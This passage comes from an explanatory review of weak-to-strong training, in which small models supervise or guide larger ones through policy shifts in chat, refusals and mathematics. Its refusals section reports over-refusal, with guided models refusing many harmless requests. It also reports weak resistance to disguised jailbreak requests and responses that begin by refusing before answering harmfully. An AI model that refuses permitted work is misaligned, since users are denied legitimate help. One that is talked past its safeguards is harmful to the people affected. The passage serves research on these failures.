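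Changing the judge made little difference. The Qwen model's average gain across the four scores was 17.5 points with the original judge, 17.3 with GPT-5, and 16.9 in a smaller evaluation with human raters. The gains therefore probably didn't come from a quirk of one judge. They could still come from style, because people also like well-organized answers.

Two of the paper's sample responses illustrate different kinds of change that ConG may have produced. Asked "Who wears short shorts?", the Llama model first gave a one-line joke naming a person it had apparently invented. After ConG, it gave a long answer with lists of athletes, young people and people in warm climates. Asked what Kevlar is made of, the Qwen model first named hexamethylenediamine, an ingredient of nylon. After ConG, it correctly named para-phenylenediamine. The second change corrects a factual error, but the larger model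 may well have already known the right chemical, and one chosen example can't show how often such corrections happen.

These gains also don't establish supervision beyond the small model's competence. After DPO, the small models already scored higher than the untrained strong models on seven of the eight measures in the table, though the strong models scored well above them after training. The preference labels for the small models' DPO came from an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, at least as large as either strong model. The small models may mainly have passed on the reward model's preferences.

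### A failed rerun of WSPO

The same paper reran WSPO as a baseline, and both students got worse. The Qwen model's average over the four scores fell from 35.2 to 25.6, and the Llama model's from 26.5 to 18.1. The original WSPO experiments used responses from an external dataset, but the rerun used responses sampled from the small model so that every method would depend only on the small model's text. The paper acknowledges that this change reduces WSPO's performance.

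The missing normalizer may explain this. Over text that the trained small model writes, the average of Δ is the KL divergence between its two checkpoints, which is never negative. WSPO at γ = 0.1 would train the strong model to raise the log-probability of this text by ten times that amount on average, which resembles imitating the weaker model. Over text from the small reference model, the average of Δ is zero or negative, so WSPO would push the strong model away from that text. In both cases, the shift common to all responses could obscure the differences between them, which are the useful part of the signal.

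This is only a conjecture, and the rerun also used different models from the original. But it makes WSPO's success with rejected responses look less general. Evidently the choice of text matters, even if the text doesn't have to be good.

### Distance between the two models

ConG's developers varied the sizes of both models within the Qwen family. Students gained more from supervisors closer to their own size. A 7-billion-parameter student, for example, gained more from a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The developers also report that larger students benefit more, because a 3-billion-parameter supervisor improved a 7-billion-parameter student more than a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor improved a 3-billion-parameter student. But the supervisors also differed in size, so the student's size may not be the cause.

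Zhu and colleagues' control seems to show the opposite, since the small model's shift helped more than the strong model's own. Both results can hold because the methods differ. ConG's students learn from text, which larger models write better. WSPO trains its students on a shift multiplied by ten, and a larger model's shift may need a smaller multiplier.

ConG also worked when the two models came from different families. The Qwen student averaged 51.7 with a small Llama model as supervisor and 52.7 with a small Qwen model. The Llama student averaged 42.8 with a Qwen supervisor and 41.6 with a Llama one. What the students learned does not depend on the models sharing their training or vocabulary, as one would expect if they learned general habits of good answering.

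### Tests with right answers

Scores on benchmarks with fixed answers don't depend on the judge's preferences. Zhu and colleagues tested the chat version of Qwen2 7B on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, and on the word problems of GSM8K. WSPO barely changed either score, but the TruthfulQA score rose from 41.00 to 47.00.

ConG had even less effect on accuracy. The Qwen model went from 71.80 to 71.42 on MMLU, from 80.44 to 80.21 on GSM8K, and from 50.18 to 50.28 on TruthfulQA. The Llama model's changes were similarly small. Win rates rose by 10 to 22 points, while knowledge and arithmetic scores changed by no more than half a point.

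The simplest reading is that the chat students learned how to present answers and perhaps which of their existing answers to give. They may also have become better at things these tests don't measure, such as noticing what a user wants. But if they had become much better at judging facts or calculations, their scores should have risen, particularly on GSM8K, where both models still had room to improve.

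WSPO's gain on TruthfulQA may reflect restyling rather than a choice of truth over popular falsehood. To isolate restyling, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* kept a pretrained Llama 2 model's internal layers fixed and trained only the last layer, which turns the hidden representation into token probabilities. The training target was the chat version's next-token probabilities. On average, this recovered 78% of the chat version's improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% of its improvement on GSM8K.

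One of their GSM8K examples asks for the cost of three kinds of pastry. The pretrained model added up the prices per dozen and answered $203. With the new last layer, it worked step by step and got all three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894. The chat version reached the correct total of $694. Setting out the steps had helped the model do most of a calculation that was already within its ability.

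The researchers call everything that the last layer can learn superficial, which covers more than style. If a model's hidden representation already contains both a myth and the truth, changing the last layer might make the model output the truth. A rise on TruthfulQA could therefore come from changes in surface habits or from better selection among answers the model already represents, so it is weak evidence that the small model's reward evaluated facts the strong model didn't know.

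### Refusals

Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends heavily on the first few words of its response. In the last-layer experiment, the pretrained and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens, and the new layer removed nearly all of this difference. It also reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 66% to zero. Refusing obvious requests therefore seems to require little more than a surface habit, which a small model should be able to teach. The researchers report that this superficial knowledge also transfers from smaller models to larger ones.

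The most detailed evidence on refusals passing from a small model to a larger one comes from *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a related method that doesn't use a policy shift. It uses a chat model with 3 billion parameters to guide models with 7 or 8 billion that had little or no safety training. For the first six tokens, the method usually gives the small and large models' next-token probabilities equal weight, translating between their vocabularies where necessary. The large model then finishes the response alone. The method produces three candidate responses this way, and a small judge picks the safest.

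These are the refusal rates for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Requests | Before | With the small model's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful (AdvBench) | 17.5 | 94.4 |
| Harmful, standard set (HarmBench) | 15.0 | 79.6 |
| Harmful, in elaborate disguises (WildJailbreak) | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | 5.6 | 40.0 |
| Harmless but easily mistaken for harmful (OR-Bench-Hard) | 11.0 | 22.3 |

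The small model was very effective against obviously harmful requests but did little against disguised ones. It also made the larger model refuse many harmless requests. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the small model's tendency to refuse too much, because changing its weight in the mixture left the rate on OR-Bench-Hard at about 20%. The pattern is roughly what one would expect if the larger model had learned to react to alarming words.

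They suggest instead that mixing fails on disguised requests because it covers only the opening tokens and the harm may come later. The small model may also have failed to recognize the requests as harmful. Either measuring the small model's own refusal rate on the same prompts or guiding the whole response would help distinguish these explanations.

The large model can begin by refusing and then give the harmful answer anyway. This happened with a model specialized in mathematics when six tokens were guided, so Chawla and colleagues extended the guidance to 20 tokens. Their main measure also counts any response containing a phrase such as "I cannot" or the word "illegal" as a refusal. A separate judge of harmfulness gave higher scores but also showed only a small improvement on disguised requests, where the share of Llama's responses rated safe rose from 21.5% to 30.1%.

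Because the method mixes in the trained small model's probabilities directly, its results don't show what a policy shift would do. In a control that comes closer to testing a shift, Chawla and colleagues replaced the small chat model with its pretrained version. The refusal rate on harmful requests was still between about 25% and 52%, which they attribute to the search over candidates. The chat version added roughly 25 points, and this difference depends on the small model's alignment. They also compared their method with Liu and colleagues' proxy tuning, which does use a shift, on a model that shares the small model's vocabulary. Direct mixing did better on five of six sets of harmful requests.

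There is almost no evidence on refusals for students trained on an implicit reward. Zhu and colleagues give one example of a refusal but no refusal benchmark, and ConG's evaluation contains no safety tests. Nobody appears to have tested such a student on harmful requests that its small supervisor fails to recognize, or on harmless requests that sound harmful. Mitchell and colleagues showed that small models can be used to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness while a larger model writes the response. This shows control over the general tendency, but not that the small models can identify which requests are dangerous.

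A large shift multiplier k can turn a small rise in the small model's refusals into near-certain refusal in the strong model's target, which is a reason to run these tests before using one. Suppose a harmless request sounds alarming, and alignment raised the small model's probability of refusing it from 2% to 5%. If the strong model starts at 1% and each request has just one possible refusal and one possible answer, the target's refusal rate is 2.5% at k = 1 but 99% at k = 10.

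Amplification could also weaken a refusal that the strong model gets right. In the earlier case of a dangerous request in technical language, suppose training lowered the small model's refusal rate from 5% to 4%. If the strong model initially refused half the time, its refusal rate would fall to 44% at k = 1 and to 9% at k = 10. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates this target. But both errors begin with changes in the small model that would hardly show up in an ordinary safety test.

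## Evidence from mathematics: small reasoning models that improve better ones

Mathematics problems have right answers, so a student cannot raise its score by writing in a style that a judge prefers. The chat students gained almost nothing on such problems. Students that learn from a small reasoning model's shift do gain, including some that started out better than the small model, but the reason is less clear. They may have learned better ways of working, become more likely to give answers they could already reach, or received information about which solutions were right.

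### Direct On-Policy Distillation

Feng and colleagues call their method Direct On-Policy Distillation, or Direct-OPD. The student writes its own solutions to a batch of mathematics problems. At each position in the first 2,048 tokens, the method takes the student's 16 most probable next tokens and computes each one's log-ratio under the small pair. It then raises the probability of tokens with high log-ratios and lowers that of tokens with low ones. The method does not use the correct answers to the problems.

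If the 16 tokens hold nearly all of the student's probability, one step changes the logit of token v in proportion to

p(v) · [r(v) − r̄]

where p(v) is the student's probability for the token, r(v) is its log-ratio and r̄ is the average log-ratio, weighted by p. Suppose the student has just finished a calculation and would continue with "So" (probability 0.7), "Wait" (0.2) or "Thus" (0.1), and the log-ratios are −0.1, +0.9 and −0.3. Then r̄ is 0.08, and the changes are proportional to −0.126, +0.164 and −0.038. The student becomes more likely to stop and reconsider. A token that it would almost never write hardly moves, because p(v) is close to zero. The small model can therefore reorder the student's options much more easily than it can add new ones.

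A KL penalty with weight α keeps the student close to its starting checkpoint. α rises by 1% when the weighted log-ratios in a batch average above zero and falls by 1% when they average below zero. A positive average means the student is already writing text that the small model's training favoured, and pushing it further risks producing text on which the small pair is unreliable.

### The central test

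The main pair of small models is R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, each with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by training Qwen models to imitate long solutions from its reasoning model R1. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The tests are the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each score is the percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts per problem.

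| Model and training | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B already scored higher than the trained small model on both exams, and they still improved. When Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B to imitate JustRL instead, its AIME 2024 score fell to about 50, close to JustRL's own. R1-Distill-7B therefore improved when it learned from how training had changed the small model, but got worse when it learned from the small model's final behaviour. This is the best evidence so far that subtracting the reference removes some of a small model's deficits.

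The largest gain, 10 points for Qwen3-1.7B, is weaker evidence for weak-to-strong training, because that student began slightly below JustRL on both exams. All three students gained less than the small model did from its own training. On AIME 2024, the small model improved by 0.97 in log-odds, Qwen3-1.7B by 0.40, and the two larger students by 0.27 each. These results show no sign of the amplification that Zhu and colleagues reported in chat. One likely reason is that these students had already trained extensively in reasoning, which left less for them to learn from the shift.

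Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a second pair, in which reinforcement learning had raised Nemotron-1.5B from 61.8 to 72.5 on AIME 2024. The trained model, QuestA, was better than both its students, so this tested robustness rather than weak supervision. Its shift raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3 to 59.0 and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3 to 61.2. Feng and colleagues also report that applying the JustRL and QuestA shifts to Qwen3-1.7B one after the other worked.

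For a given number of reinforcement learning steps, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model and transferring its shift with Direct-OPD mostly gave R1-Distill-7B a higher AIME 2025 score than training the larger model directly. It also took less compute. A run of 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model and 320 hours for the large one, while the transfer took 4 hours on 8 processors. The shift from the small model's first 300 steps helped less than shifts from later checkpoints. In short runs like these, a small model seems able to learn much of what reinforcement learning would have taught the larger one.

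### What a gain of 5 points can show

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so Qwen3-4B's gain of 5.1 points is about 1.5 problems, or 49 more correct solutions in 960 attempts. The gain has a standard error of at most 2 points from sampling those attempts, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it. The choice of problems adds more uncertainty. If the gains on individual problems had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 30 of them would have a standard error of 2.7. But scores improved in all ten before-and-after comparisons across the two small pairs, so the method very probably works. The size of the gains is less certain, partly because Feng and colleagues also used AIME scores to compare training lengths and penalties.

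The 49 extra solutions could have come from many problems that Qwen3-4B already solved about half the time, or mostly from one problem that it had never solved and now always solves. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second would suggest that the student had learned to solve something new.

The average also doesn't show whether the student improved on problems beyond its supervisor's competence. JustRL could have scored 51.3% by solving anywhere from 16 to all 30 of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Feng and colleagues do not break down any result by whether the small model ever solves the problem, although their 32 attempts per problem would have allowed a rough breakdown. Their experiments therefore show that a student can outperform its supervisor and improve on its untrained state, but not whether it improves on problems that the supervisor can neither solve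 nor judge.

### What changed in the students' solutions

Feng and colleagues checked whether the students were becoming copies of JustRL by counting how many of the 16 most likely next tokens each student shared with it. The overlap was high for R1-Distill-7B, which is from the same model family. It stayed lower for the Qwen3 students, but they still improved. The students' next-token choices also remained varied, so they had not collapsed onto a few continuations.

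Training covered only the first 2,048 tokens, but it changed the predictions of the student, Qwen3-1.7B, well beyond that point. Feng and colleagues took 64 fixed long solutions and measured, at each position, how far the student's likely next tokens were ones to which JustRL gave a higher probability than R1-Distill-1.5B did. After 40 steps of training, this measure had risen across about 16,000 tokens, so the student had evidently learned more than a different way to start a solution.

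Training on the first 6,000 tokens moved the student even further in JustRL's direction, but its average score on the two exams was 45.6, compared with 48.8 after training on 2,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues suggest that text late in a solution is unfamiliar to both small checkpoints, which makes their log-ratios large but unreliable. For some pairs of models, a higher reward also came with lower accuracy, so following a small model's shift more closely does not always help, even when following it moderately does.

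### Guiding a large model as it writes

Other researchers have added a small reasoning pair's logit difference to a larger model's logits as it writes, as Liu and colleagues did for chat. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first measured how much reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of tokens. A trained version of Qwen 2.5 32B wrote 50 solutions to competition problems, which they fed token by token to the untrained version. At 95.2% of positions, the untrained model's most likely next token was the one the trained model had written. The two versions differed mainly on words that begin a check, abandon a step or open another approach.

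This agreement is less striking than it sounds, because most tokens in a calculation follow almost automatically from the ones before. The remaining 4.8% is also 48 tokens in a 1,000-token solution, enough to change how it proceeds. Still, the result suggests looking for the effect of training in those tokens, and it led Ouyang and colleagues to expect that a small model's changes there would suit a larger model too.

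The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy with shifts from smaller Qwen 2.5 models. The figures in brackets are the scores of the trained small models on their own.

| Source of the shift | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 33.1 | 93.1 |
| 1.5B model | 73.7 | 12.5 | 54.7 | 25.1 | 36.7 | 93.3 |
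| 7B model | 79.0 (76.3) | 16.4 (15.6) | 58.4 (55.9) | 32.0 (25.9) | 41.7 (39.5) | 94.4 (91.9) |
| 14B model | 80.7 (78.2) | 18.3 (14.4) | 65.2 (58.7) | 34.2 (32.2) | 43.5 (42.9) | 95.3 (94.6) |
| Reinforcement learning on the 32B model itself | 81.3 | 27.6 | 69.6 | 33.6 | 44.9 | 95.7 |

With the 7B and 14B shifts, the guided model beat both the unguided model and the trained small model on every test. These accuracies imply that, on average, the 1.5B shift recovered about 27% of the gain from direct reinforcement learning, the 7B shift about 63% and the 14B shift about 85%. The 1.5B figure may be too low, because the guided model received a different prompt from the one used to train the 1.5B model.

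Two features of the set-up make these results look like stronger evidence for weak-to-strong training than they are. The unguided models chose the most likely token at each step, while the others sampled, so the comparison isn't exact. And the trained 7B model was already better than the untrained 32B model on five of the six tests. The 14B shift recovered the smallest share of the gain, 62%, on AIME, the hardest test, as one would expect if a small model's training provides less information about problems it seldom solves. But the shift recovered more on Minerva and OlympiadBench, the next hardest tests, than on AMC, and AIME's 30 problems are too few to show whether recovery falls with difficulty.

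*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method, ThinkLogit. In it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model guides Qwen2.5-32B, which was not trained to write long solutions.

| Test | Guide alone | Large model alone | Large model with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
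| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 |

The guide is R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek made from the reference model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by training it to imitate R1, a far stronger model. The shift from reference to guide may therefore include behavior that a small model could not have found by its own trial and error.

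Zhang and colleagues also tried guides trained by reinforcement learning, which produced smaller gains. A guide trained on a single mathematics problem raised Qwen2.5-32B from 14.6 to 17.5 on AIME 2024 and from 8.3 to 11.2 on AIME 2025. Another, DeepScaleR-1.5B, raised the much stronger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 45.8 to 47.5 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on the same two tests. With eight attempts at each problem, each gain amounts to four to seven extra correct answers in 240 attempts, so none is convincing alone. If the gain from the single-problem guide is real, it is hard to attribute to new mathematical knowledge.

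Longer answers do not explain ThinkLogit's success. Zhang and colleagues made the large model write more by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and separately by showing it an example of a long solution. Both methods produced longer answers, but accuracy was generally lower than with ThinkLogit and sometimes fell below the unassisted model's. After an inserted "Wait", the model often just repeated its conclusion.

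### Gains from rewards without information

A model's accuracy can rise substantially even when its reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The same method often failed on Llama and OLMo 2 models.

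Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping in GRPO, the algorithm that Feng and colleagues also used for their small teachers. Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further in the same direction once it has changed by a set proportion, typically 20%. Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average, except where clipping removes one of them. A token that starts with a probability of 0.1 can only be pushed down once it passes 0.12. A token that starts at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its increases, but it does block further decreases below 0.72. Training therefore strengthens the model's existing tendencies, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

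Other papers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that random rewards activate memorized answers. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), when rewards are random, clipping mainly changes how spread out a model's choices are. The question is still open, according to the review, because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

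The prompt matters. In a post on the same research, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, changing the prompt without any training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning should at least show that it beats giving the untrained model a few worked examples.

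So a student's improvement under an implicit reward does not prove that Δ tracks correctness. A small model trained on random rewards would also have a shift, and that shift might help a student by making familiar methods more likely. It is reasonable to suspect this here because JustRL and R1-Distill-7B both descend from Qwen2.5-Math models. Feng and colleagues did not test a shift from random-reward training.

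R1-Distill-7B gained 8.3 points on AIME 2025 under Direct-OPD, which counts against the most skeptical explanation. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on that exam. DeepSeek released R1-Distill-7B in January 2025, before the exam took place, so its original training cannot have included those problems.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

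What a small model's shift can teach depends on what reinforcement learning taught the small model. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected score on that problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt (k = 1), it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (k = 256). A large k therefore reveals solutions that a model can produce but rarely does.

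In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, an original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

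With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six problems they could classify. So lucky guesses don't explain most of the result. The untrained model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two AIME problems.

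This has an unwelcome consequence for an implicit reward. For any problem, averaging over the small reference model's own right answers gives

average of exp(Δ) = trained success rate / reference success rate

Suppose training lowers the success rate on a hard problem from 2% to 0.5%. Then exp(Δ) averages 0.25 over the right answers and about 1.015 over the wrong ones, so the reward on that problem favours wrong answers. A small model can therefore improve overall and still give a misleading reward on the hard problems where supervision matters most. A fall in pass@256 is a reason to expect the same problem when the reward is applied to a strong model's answers, but those answers may differ from the small model's, so the reward's ranking of them needs to be measured separately.

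Yue and colleagues' tests included models from the collection that supplied RAST's Qwen shifts. Training that mostly made small models produce their existing solutions more often was therefore enough to improve a larger model.

Replies to Yue and colleagues suggest that their finding reflects common training methods rather than a limit on all reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, the new solutions may have come from the teacher. The two results are compatible, because Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve.

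*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their untrained versions up to k = 16, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. Sixteen attempts are too few to contradict Yue and colleagues, whose curves often crossed at much higher k. But the difference between sizes is relevant because Feng and colleagues' main supervisors have 1.5 billion parameters. If small models gain the least new ability from reinforcement learning, their shifts are unlikely to contain much new ability.

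### Better ways of working

If the shift teaches reasoning habits, its effect should be concentrated where a model decides what to do next and should carry over to other subjects and model families. The student should also sometimes solve problems that neither model could solve alone.

Most of the results fit this reading. Ouyang and colleagues found the changes where it predicts them. ThinkLogit's guide also improved science and programming scores, and it raised the MATH-500 scores of Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models by up to 25.9 points. The guided model's solutions contained far more words such as "alternatively", "mistake" and "verify". This count is crude because the word list also includes "but" and "again", though accuracy rose too.

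Zhang and colleagues give an example in which both models fail alone. The problem describes a cubic polynomial whose value at 5 is 15. The guide answered 100 and the large model answered 55. With guidance, the large model started to write a program, noticed that it wouldn't work, switched to algebra, questioned an awkward fraction and reached 15. This is one selected case, but it shows how a small model's habit could help a more skilled model.

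The guide had taught the guided model to keep checking its work, but checking could not supply the ideas it was missing on two problems it failed. One required recognizing that a family of line segments touches a certain curve. The model set up the equations correctly but missed this idea, repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens, and guessed. In the other, it assumed that the digits in a sum would not carry, found a contradiction, and kept rereading the question instead of dropping the assumption.

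Habits should help most when the student doesn't already have them. That would explain why the 32-billion-parameter models without reasoning training gained more from guidance than Qwen3-4B gained from Direct-OPD.

### Answers already within reach

On the elicitation reading, the student could already give the better answers with enough attempts or a better prompt. Uninformative rewards should then produce part of the gain, and models already performing near their potential should gain little.

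Some of the RAST results look like elicitation. Llama 3.1 70B scored 56.1% on GSM8K's primary-school problems before guidance and 82.2% with a shift from an 8-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model could surely do more arithmetic than that first score suggests. The small model had trained on problems from the same collection, so its shift could also have guided the larger model toward the expected kind of answer. The results of Shao and colleagues and of Yue and colleagues make elicitation plausible for the Qwen models as well.

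The simplest form of elicitation explains Direct-OPD less well, because the students already wrote long solutions in the right format and the gains survived on AIME 2025. The students might still have found the same answers without this training, given more attempts. Comparing pass@k at large k would test this, but Feng and colleagues don't report that comparison. Tests of other guided models used only small k. Ouyang and colleagues went up to k = 32, where RAST matched or beat the directly trained model and sometimes the untrained one. Zhang and colleagues stopped at k = 16, where a version of ThinkLogit with a specially trained guide led the unguided model by about 17 points on AIME 2025, or five problems. Yue and colleagues often had to draw many more than 16 samples before an untrained model caught up.

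Even a lead at very large k would not show that the small model had judged anything correctly. Suppose a solution requires the student to reconsider at five separate points, and it does so with probability 5% each time. It would reconsider at all five in about three of every ten million attempts, so the solution would not appear in any feasible pass@k test. If training raises each probability to 50%, the student reconsiders at all five in about 3% of attempts. It can now produce a solution that was practically absent from its earlier samples, although the small model only taught it to reconsider more often.

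### Judgement of content

If the small model's reward recognized correct mathematics that the student did not, the student's gains on each problem should track how the reward ranks solutions to that problem. More capable small models should also make better supervisors, and the steps that determine whether a solution is right or wrong should be among the most useful parts of the signal.

Larger supervisors did work better in the experiments on guided writing. Besides the rise in RAST's recovery rates, replacing ThinkLogit's 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the large model's AIME 2024 score from 22.5 to 35.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the guide transfers specific reasoning capabilities as well as a style. That may be right, but the larger guide, R1-Distill-7B, was hardly a weak supervisor. Feng and colleagues measured it at 56.7 on the same exam, with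 a much higher limit on length. A larger model may also have better habits, such as checking its work at more useful points.

Direct-OPD used two supervisors of the same size, QuestA and JustRL. QuestA scored 21 points higher on AIME 2024, yet its shift helped Qwen3-1.7B about as much as JustRL's did (10.7 points compared with 10.0) and R1-Distill-7B slightly less (4.9 compared with 6.4). If the shifts mainly conveyed judgement about solutions, QuestA's should have helped more. The comparison isn't clean, because reinforcement learning had improved QuestA less than it had improved JustRL. Still, the number of problems a supervisor could solve evidently didn't determine how much its shift helped.

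The design of Direct-OPD also leaves little opportunity to score finished solutions for correctness. Reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens on problems this difficult, so much of the training text must have stopped before the final answer. Each token gets credit only for its own log-ratio, so a score late in the text could not change the credit given to earlier steps. The small pair's log-ratios could still have favored a promising plan or penalized a false early step, but scoring more of the solution, which would have given the pair more mathematics to evaluate, made the student worse.

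None of these experiments measured whether Δ ranked the students' right solutions above their wrong ones, on either hard or easy problems. A small model could therefore have had some ability to tell them apart that the experiments didn't detect. But better habits and some elicitation can explain the gains without that ability, and this explanation is also consistent with the failures.

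## What the strong model does where the small model is wrong

A small model that supervises beyond its competence will sometimes give a wrong signal. Whether the strong model copies these mistakes depends largely on whether they form a pattern it can learn. Most of the evidence comes from strong models trained on a small model's labels, and only some of it applies to strong models trained on a policy shift.

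### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a small model chooses between two answers to questions about ten kinds of unit conversion, such as miles to kilometres, and 70% of its choices are correct. It might misread digits, so that a random 30% of its choices are wrong within every kind. Or it might have learned three of the ten conversion factors wrongly, so that it is always wrong about those three kinds and always right about the other seven.

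Suppose a student chooses between the true and the wrong conversion factor for each kind, picking whichever agrees with more of the labels. The table shows the student's expected accuracy.

| Labels for each kind | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 70% |

More data removes the effect of random errors but doesn't help with systematic ones. To resist systematic errors, the student needs another source of information, such as knowledge of the true factors from pretraining.

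A language model gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are deterministic. They still act as random noise for a student that learns no pattern in them. A larger student can learn more patterns, and with enough training it can memorize individual labels. The same errors may therefore average out early in training and do harm later.

With an implicit reward, the student would learn the three wrong factors only if the small model had picked them up during its own training, because subtracting the reference cancels any errors that the training did not change.

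### Which model was right on each item

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* shows, item by item, what students do with wrong labels. The study followed the design of Burns and colleagues, using 12 pairs of open-weight models. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. All 15 tasks were two-way choices about language. The researchers also trained a copy of each strong model on correct labels for half of the training data, to estimate how much of its knowledge good supervision could elicit.

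The strong model's average accuracy before this training was 75.1%. The supervisor averaged 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the elicited copy 86.3%. The researchers then divided the test items by whether the supervisor and the elicited copy had each answered them correctly. The shares in the table are estimates from the average accuracies.

| Which model was right | Share of test items | Student's accuracy |
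|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 97% |
| Only the elicited copy | 10% | 72% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42% |
| Neither | 11% | 12% |

The student was right on 72% of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the elicited copy got right. The researchers attribute this to elicitation, because the supervisor could not have supplied those answers. But the student may already have answered many of these items correctly before training, and the sorting doesn't separate those answers from the ones that training brought out. The student repeated the supervisor's mistakes on the other 28%. It repeated about 44% of the supervisor's mistakes on the items it had trained on, so part of what it had copied did not carry over to new questions.

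The researchers attribute the 42% in the third row to knowledge that only the supervisor had. These correct answers add about 1 point to the student's overall accuracy, compared with about 7 points from the row above. Even 1 point may overstate the supervisor's contribution. The study compares the 42% with a baseline of about 11%, the share of predictions that changed when the researchers trained on a different random half of the data. But two versions of a model with equal accuracy must gain as many right answers as they lose, so if 11% of predictions change, about 5.5% change from wrong to right. The elicited copy was wrong on only 13.7% of items, so if the 11% holds for the strong model, retraining it on other correct labels would fix about 40% of its errors without help from the supervisor.

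The student learned some of the supervisor's particular knowledge during training. It was right on 59% of the training items that only the supervisor had right. It is less clear how much of that knowledge the student could use on new questions.

Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The study measures similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the models' difference in accuracy. When both models make the same mistake, neither the student's knowledge nor the supervisor's labels can correct it. Shared mistakes may become more common, because among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

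The averages exclude three other weak supervisors that the researchers tried. On some tasks, the student became less accurate after training because the supervisor was worse than the student had been at the start. The published results therefore describe supervisors that were, on average, better than the untrained student. Learning from such supervisors is an easier test than learning from one that is worse than the student.

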